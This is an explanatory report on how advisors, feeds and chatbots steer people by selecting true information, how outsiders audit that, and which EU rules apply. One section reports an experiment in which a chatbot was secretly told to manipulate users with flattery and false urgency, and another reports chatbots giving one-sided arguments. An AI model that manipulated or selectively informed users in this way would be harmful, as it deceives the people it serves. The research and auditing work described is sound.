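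Researchers who can't run a platform's algorithm directly can create test accounts. For example, they might click only on alarming stories with one new account and only on reassuring stories with another, then record what the platform shows each account next. They control everything the accounts do, so a difference between the feeds must come from the clicks or from chance. But a few days of scripted clicking may not resemble years of real use, and a platform that recognises the test accounts could treat them differently from real users.

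Haak and Schaer used a simpler version of this method, with automated queries. They entered the names of 55 German politicians into Google, recorded the suggested searches, entered each suggestion as a new query, and repeated this for up to eight levels. They also added each letter of the alphabet to the original names. Over two days in February 2022 they collected 21,407 suggestions, whereas a single query yields at most ten.

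Google's search suggestions about serving ministers were more often political and less often personal than those about other politicians, while suggestions about former ministers were more often personal. The evidence is modest because the researchers tested many differences, and some would look significant by chance. It is also unclear whether Google caused these differences, since its suggestions draw on earlier searches and people may be more curious about the private lives of politicians who have left office. The researchers had no record of those searches, so they had no base rate to compare the suggestions with.

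### Donated data

Volunteers can also give researchers a record of what they saw, for example by installing a browser extension. Gauthier and colleagues used one in the experiment on X, so they had a baseline for comparison without the company's cooperation.

The algorithmic feed contained only two or three more conservative posts per 100 than the chronological one, a difference no single user could have noticed. To detect it with 5 percent error rates, an auditor needs about 4,600 posts from each feed, or 100 posts from each of 46 people. The real number is higher, because posts in one person's feed tend to resemble each other.

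Donated chats are one of the few ways to study private conversations with chatbots. But the chats that Mehta and colleagues analysed came from just 19 people, most of them from a support group, so they can show what happened in those conversations but not how common it is.

### Paired prompts

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no list of available items to draw a baseline from. But an outsider can ask it the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and compare the answers. This in effect applies Cen and Shah's audit to a conversation instead of a feed. The assumption that items are independent is also easier to meet, because each test can begin with a new conversation.

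Selected facts are harder for a user to spot than fabricated ones, but an outsider can detect selection quickly by posing as users with opposing views and comparing the replies. If the vaccine is safe, the factual chatbot that always picks the headline its user would prefer shows an alarming one to 64 percent of users who say "dangerous" and 16 percent of those who say "safe". An auditor needs only about 20 conversations of each kind to detect this gap with 5 percent error rates, or about 90 of each if half of the chatbot's replies are impartial. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the vaccine is safe, because an impartial chatbot would show both groups the same mix of headlines.

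Conlon and Schwardmann used a related method. They checked 102 chatbots using opening messages from people who leaned different ways, and found one-sided arguments in every chatbot.

Like Cen and Shah's audit, paired prompts can't detect a chatbot that favours "dangerous" whatever the user says, because it will give both users the same answers. They also work best for short conversations, since a chatbot may adapt to a user over months and an auditor would have to reproduce that history to find out what it shows that user.

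### Access to platform data in the European Union

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of the data that outsiders lack. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about 10 percent of its population. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, civic debate and public health (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A study of slanted vaccine news could therefore qualify. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

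Researchers have had little success so far in getting data from platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises a September 2026 talk on the subject by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Article 40(12) of the Act covers public data, but platforms disagree about what counts as public, have very different application procedures and don't always respond to enquiries. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, but regulators had not approved any requests for it at the time of the talk.

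A request for non-public data has to meet strict conditions. Applicants must

- work at an academic institution and have no commercial interests
- show that they can't get the data in another way
- have a plan for protecting the data
- apply separately for each platform.

Applicants don't have to live in the EU. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. Applicants have to work out what data to ask for, because platforms' data catalogues are still superficial.

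To detect selection, researchers need to know which items were available and which ones each user saw. Public data can partly show what was available, but records of what individuals saw are more likely to count as non-public. Weller recommends combining official access with donated data and scraping (automatically collecting material from web pages). Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, in which different users get different versions of a feature. These results would be particularly useful because they can show what the same platform recommends under two different rules.

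#### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X for breaking the Digital Services Act, its first decision of this kind. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan to comply in July 2026. X promised to process researchers' applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping.

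The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission responded by clarifying several points X must take into account. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so it is too early to tell whether access has improved.

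Other recent steps concern different parts of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* (November 2026) describes binding promises to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026), the Commission also began collecting views that month on how platforms should run their public ad databases. Those databases could help researchers study which ads a platform carries, but not how it selects ordinary posts.

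In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. The Act has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT now includes a search function. The listing allows researchers to apply for ChatGPT's data under Article 40. Private conversations would presumably count as non-public data, so researchers would need a kind of approval that nobody had obtained by September.

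## What would prevent or limit the steering?

The most dependable way to limit steering is to give the advisor less to choose from. Rival advisors, disclosed motives, warnings and legal duties can also help, but each works only under certain conditions, and some can leave the learner worse informed.

### Restricting what the advisor can report

A rule-maker can test reporting rules with Bird and Frug's theorem, which gives the conditions under which a learner must eventually find out the truth. They work out which mixes of reports an advisor could produce in each state of the world, then tighten the rule until no mix is possible in more than one state. The table applies this test to the two-headline example, where each headline has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth.

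| Rule for the advisor | Possible share of alarming headlines if safe | Possible share if dangerous | Learning guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show either headline | 16–64% | 36–84% | No |
| Toss a coin on three mornings in four, choose freely on the rest | 34–46% | 54–66% | Yes |
| Always toss a coin | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Show both, or report how many of the two are alarming | 40% | 60% | Yes, and about twice as fast |

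The last three rules also protect a naive learner, because under them fewer than half of the headlines about a safe vaccine are alarming. The advisor can keep some freedom, as the second row shows. The ranges stop overlapping once a coin flip makes the choice on more than 7/12 of mornings (about 58 percent).

Much less randomness is enough if the friend knows which headlines were chosen by coin flip, because the friend can then ignore the others. With one labelled random headline every ten days, the friend would take about 19 months to become 99 percent sure of the truth. A social media platform could speed this up by including several such items a day in its feed, and could still choose most posts for their relevance.

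Another possible rule limits how much the advisor may leave out. An advisor who may withhold only one headline a day can still mislead a naive learner when there are two, three or four headlines that day, but not when there are five or more. If the vaccine is safe, the advisor can raise the share of alarming headlines among those shown to at most 49.7 percent with five headlines a day and 44 percent with ten.

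To prevent steering, summaries must follow a fixed formula. Bird and Frug's analyst, who discards one of three numbers and averages the other two, can sometimes make the reports look the same in both states. If the analyst must average all three, the reports again reveal the state.

All of these rules require someone to know what information the advisor started with. Drug regulators can know this because companies must register their trials in advance, but there is no such registry for news stories. Choosing between two headlines by coin toss also preserves any slant the newspapers introduced when they decided what to print. The theorem guarantees only that the learner will eventually find out the truth, which may be too late for someone who has to decide about a vaccine this month.

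### Advisors who want opposite things

Courts and newspapers rely on another safeguard, competition, in which each side brings up what the other leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works if the parties can provide only verifiable information. A sophisticated learner who knows what the parties want may not need competition, because they can infer that whatever a party withholds is unfavourable to it. Competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated learner, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises this condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

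Suppose a second advisor, who favours "safe", sees the same two headlines each morning as the first, who favours "dangerous", and each shows the friend one. On mixed mornings, the first advisor shows the alarming headline and the second shows the reassuring one. If they also show different headlines on the other mornings, the friend sees both headlines every day. Even a naive friend then becomes 99 percent sure of the truth in about 28 days, although both advisors are as biased as before.

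This protection is fragile. If the advisor who favours "dangerous" chooses from five headlines a day and the rival chooses from two others, the naive friend takes about ten weeks to become 99 percent sure that the safe vaccine is dangerous. If both have ten, almost every day brings one alarming and one reassuring headline, and the friend needs more than two and a half years to learn that the vaccine is safe. The friend would do far better if the advisors could show as many headlines as they liked, because one would show all the alarming ones and the other all the reassuring ones.

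For competition to limit the steering, rivals must also want different things. Two outlets that depend on attention for income may both favour alarming stories, whatever their politics. Neither then gains from telling the friend that the vaccine is safe.

#### When competition produces silence

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition reduces information. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug seems better. The other half buy only if a drug has more than a 50 percent chance of working well for them. Each company can either publish information that lets patients find out whether its drug suits them or publish nothing. The table shows the share of patients who buy each drug.

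| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | Company 1: 20%, company 2: 40% | 34% each |

Each company sells more by withholding information about its own drug, whatever the other does, so neither publishes. If they coordinated, both would publish, and they and their patients would be better off. Competition would get the information published if each company could also publish information about its rival's drug, because each would gain by doing so.

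Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition never leads to less information than collusion if each party can, on its own, bring about any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. This supports rules that let critics test a product or examine a platform's data, since an advisor's rivals can then reveal what the advisor withholds. But the model assumes that learners can process everything without effort, so nobody can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. Social media users have limited time, so flooding them with posts may be an effective way to hide something.

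In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) find that neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated buyers necessarily protects buyers who read too little into a seller's silence about quality. Exploitation is a particular risk when there are many sophisticated buyers, and campaigns to educate consumers can encourage it. Mandatory disclosure makes the market efficient again in their model, but it shifts some of the gains from consumers to firms.

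### Revealing what the advisor stands to gain

Financial advisors earn commissions, and influencers earn money from sponsors. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2025) shows that making them reveal these interests can lead them to disclose less about the products.

In her model, an advisor knows a product's value to the buyer and the commission on its sale. The advisor commits in advance to a rule for when to reveal the value and when to say nothing. The buyer knows the rule but not the commission. A regulator considers requiring the advisor to reveal the commission.

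Suppose products are equally likely to be good or poor, and the commission is equally likely to be €10 or €1. The regulation's effect depends on how buyers respond to uncertainty.

| | Chance of a sale if the product is known to be poor | If its quality is unknown | If it is known to be good | What an advisor with a known commission does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 0% | 60% | 80% | Says nothing and makes a sale 60% of the time |
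| Market B | 0% | 20% | 80% | Reveals every product's quality and makes a sale 40% of the time |

An advisor with a hidden commission can earn more in market A by disclosing selectively than by always staying silent, an average of €3.65 per customer instead of €3.30. The advisor reveals the quality of good products with a high commission and poor products with a low one, and says nothing about the rest. That leaves poor products with a high commission and good products with a low one. Buyers know this, so they infer that each undisclosed product has a 50 percent chance of being good, and they buy 60 percent of the time. The good products in this group therefore help to sell the poor ones, which pay the advisor more.

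This rule steers buyers toward products with high commissions, but it also lets them learn the quality of half the products. If the regulator makes commissions public, the advisor in market A stops revealing anything, so buyers know less about what they are buying. In market B, the advisor reveals everything when commissions are public, but would gain by holding some information back if commissions were hidden.

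Onuchic suggests that markets with many competing sellers tend to resemble market B, because an uncertain buyer can easily go elsewhere. Revealing motives may therefore work best where buyers already have alternatives. If the advisor can't commit to a disclosure rule and instead decides case by case, the regulation never makes the buyer worse off. This assumption may fit a one-time salesperson better than an influencer with a reputation for candid reviews.

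Requiring advisors to reveal their motives may also weaken their incentive to learn about products. *Information Acquisition and Disclosure by Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2021) finds that hidden motives can give an advisor an extra reason to find out exactly how good a product is. A buyer may therefore prefer a well-informed advisor with hidden interests to a transparent one who knows less.

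### Warning the learner

Warnings try to make the learner more like an informed one, without changing what the advisor chooses to disclose. The two most relevant experiments found large effects, but the researchers in both already knew what the bias was.

#### Alerts on search results

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested warnings on a mock search engine shortly before the 2015 British election. The 3,600 participants, most of them American, searched through 30 real web pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. For two-thirds of them, the ranking put all the pages favouring one candidate first. Some saw no warning, some saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and others saw the banner plus a label on each result.

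| | No warning | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Participants who mentioned the bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

The labels seem to have worked partly by making people's reading less one-sided, as well as by making them more sceptical. Participants who could see where the other candidate's pages began clicked on them more often and spent more time on them.

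Without a warning banner, participants who mentioned the bias shifted further toward the favoured candidate than those who did not (67.9 against 36.8 percent). With the banner, participants who mentioned the bias shifted slightly less than the others (16.7 against 23.6 percent). This suggests that telling people which way a ranking leans helps, but a vague impression that something is wrong may not.

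Only a ranking that alternated between the two candidates eliminated the effect. Epstein and colleagues compare this to an equal-time rule and suggest regulators might need to impose one on election searches. Such a rule suits a choice between two candidates better than a question of fact, where equal time can hide which way most of the evidence points.

General warnings are also less effective on questions of fact. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others in which people searched a random mix of pages for and against vaccination. A warning that they might see misleading information had little or no effect on their knowledge and attitudes unless it came with facts they could understand.

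#### Notices during a chat

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in conversations with a manipulative chatbot. They asked 488 Americans to seek its advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money, and secretly instructed it to steer them toward a harmful view. Each participant sent seven to ten messages. After the chatbot's third reply, about half saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim.

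On a scale from 0 to 100, participants without notices moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, while those with notices moved 3.3 points, a 78 percent smaller shift. Participants who saw the notices also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, and its advice as more biased. Their intention to follow the advice fell too, but less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions did.

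Most participants did not argue with the chatbot about its motives. Participants questioned its intentions in fewer than 5 percent of their messages and showed no resistance in about 40 percent. The notices seem to have protected many people who never challenged the chatbot directly.

The main weakness is that the notices relied on inside information. The chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface displayed them. A company could monitor its own chatbot's plans, but an outside warning system would have only the text. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, and an AI classifier scored no higher than 0.11 with them.

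The tactics in the experiment included flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority, which leave traces in the wording. A chatbot that only omits true facts may leave no such trace, so a warning about selective disclosure would have to draw on evidence from outside the conversation. The experiment also lasted one session, and people may start to ignore notices they see every day.

#### Do warnings lower trust in honest advice?

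Warnings might also reduce trust in impartial advice, but neither experiment can show by how much, because neither put a false warning on impartial advice. In the search experiment, participants with the balanced ranking saw a notice saying the page did not appear to be biased. Smith and colleagues had no honest chatbot for comparison. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both of their groups, but they measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among participants who had seen the notices, which is weak evidence that warnings about one chatbot can affect the reputation of others.

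Even an accurate warning system can give many false warnings if few advisors are biased. Suppose 100 of 2,000 advisors select what they disclose, and the system catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the impartial ones. It will flag 95 advisors who select and 95 who don't, so half of its warnings will be wrong. In the vaccine example, a wrong warning can lead the friend to correct for a bias that the advisor doesn't have and become nearly certain of the wrong answer.

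Correct warnings do not always protect people, either. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who learned of an advisor's bias still gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

A safer warning would identify what is missing without commenting on the advisor's character. "This page shows 4 of the 30 studies on this question" is useful to a reader whether or not the source is biased. Enke's hint to consider the missing numbers worked this way.

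### What an honest advisor should tell a misled learner

An honest advisor is rarely a learner's only source of information. People who read a health agency's figures also read newspapers and social media, and may misjudge those sources. *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026) uses the example of an investor to show that more honest information can then make matters worse.

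Suppose two assets each return 4.2 percent. An investor sees two published figures, the return on the first asset and the average of both returns. The investor wrongly believes that the publishers count the first asset at twice what an ordinary person could earn from it, and so concludes that it returns 2.1 percent. The investor estimates the second asset's return correctly. An honest advisor then discloses the sum of the two returns, 8.4 percent, and makes sure the investor understands what it means.

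| | True return | Investor's estimate before | Investor's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First asset | 4.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Second asset | 4.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Both added together | 8.4% | 6.3% | 8.0% |

The estimate of the sum improves, but both separate estimates get worse. The investor can't reconcile all three figures with the mistaken belief about the publishers, so the investor settles on the closest fit, which raises the estimate for the wrong asset.

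Kornemann proves that a new source can't harm a learner who is estimating a single number and understands that source. If there are several unknowns, any new source can do harm under some misperception of the learner's other sources, even a very small one. The advisor needs to know how the learner thinks those other sources work, and can then always design information that does no harm. Knowing exactly how they actually work isn't enough. For example, a health agency might ask people what they have read and what they took it to mean before deciding which figures to publish. This would be harder with a large audience, whose members may misunderstand their other sources in different ways.

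#### Evidence that someone else will explain

Learners may also hear a biased explanation of honest data. In *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, Jain (2023) considers a researcher who wants a voter to make the right decision about a strict immigration policy, and a politician who always wants the voter to support it. The voter doesn't know how the data arise and believes whichever of the two explanations makes the observed result more likely.

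Suppose the voter thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the policy would work and will support it if that reaches 50 percent. The researcher runs a study that always gives the right answer, so an unfavourable result had a 60 percent chance under the researcher's explanation. The politician replies that such a result always occurs if the policy works, and two-thirds of the time if it doesn't. The voter finds the politician's explanation more convincing because it gives the result an 80 percent chance. Under that explanation, the result raises the voter's belief that the policy works to 50 percent, so the voter supports it.

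The voter now supports the policy whatever the study finds, and is right only 40 percent of the time. Without the study, the voter would have opposed the policy and been right 60 percent of the time.

The researcher can do better with a less precise study, which also gives an unfavourable result half the time when the policy works. Under the researcher's explanation, that result then has an 80 percent chance too. Jain assumes that the voter believes the researcher when the two explanations fit equally well, so the voter makes the right decision 80 percent of the time.

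Jain mentions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published only part of its data on the effects of vaccination, to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. People who find out about this selective disclosure have a reason to discount what the agency publishes later. The model leaves out this loss of trust, and it assumes that voters don't become suspicious of an explanation that a politician came up with after seeing the result.

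### What European law requires

The European Union has rules on ranking and manipulation, but none requires a platform to show a fair sample of the evidence. The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others since February 2024.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily. These rules apply to the ranking of true content as well as false, but the explanations may not help much. Users who are told that a feed favours posts likely to interest them still don't learn that 64 percent of the vaccine headlines it shows are alarming, or what the share would be under an impartial rule.

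Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling (the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests). This limits how closely a system can match what it shows to what each user wants to hear. It doesn't limit an advisor who favours "dangerous" for everyone, since that takes no personal data. The option may also come too late for existing users, who may keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, as users did on X.

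Economic theory supports banning the use of personal data only under certain conditions. *Hypertargeting, Limited Attention, and Privacy* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2013) models firms and campaigns that use such data to decide which facts to show each person. In the model, a ban on collecting the data helps naive consumers when competition is limited and firms can charge different people different prices. A later version, *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (2019), shows that selective disclosure can also benefit both senders and receivers. For example, someone with little time may prefer the two facts most relevant to them over two chosen at random.

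The Digital Services Act covers true but selectively chosen content most directly through its rules on systemic risk. Very large platforms must assess how their recommender systems affect elections, public debate and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. These duties apply even when the content is legal and true. But platforms have considerable freedom to decide which steps are reasonable, and outsiders need the kind of data discussed under Article 40 to check the platforms' conclusions.

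#### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. One is the use of subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously distort people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must

- noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision
- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
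- cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This wording does not require the content to be false. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and a selection of true headlines can mislead. A chatbot that deliberately hid reassuring evidence, leading a patient to refuse a vital vaccine, could plausibly meet all the conditions.

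It is less clear whether the Act covers unplanned selection. The distortion can be the technique's aim or only its effect, and under the Act's preamble nobody need have intended the harm. But the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and a feed that learned to show alarming headlines because they get more clicks may not meet that condition. The preamble also exempts ordinary lawful advertising, which is often selective.

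Proof would be difficult in either case because a regulator would have to show what the person would have decided after seeing a fairer selection, which again requires a baseline. The ban is also easiest to apply to one serious decision with an identifiable victim, whereas many effects of selective disclosure are small for each person and spread over millions.
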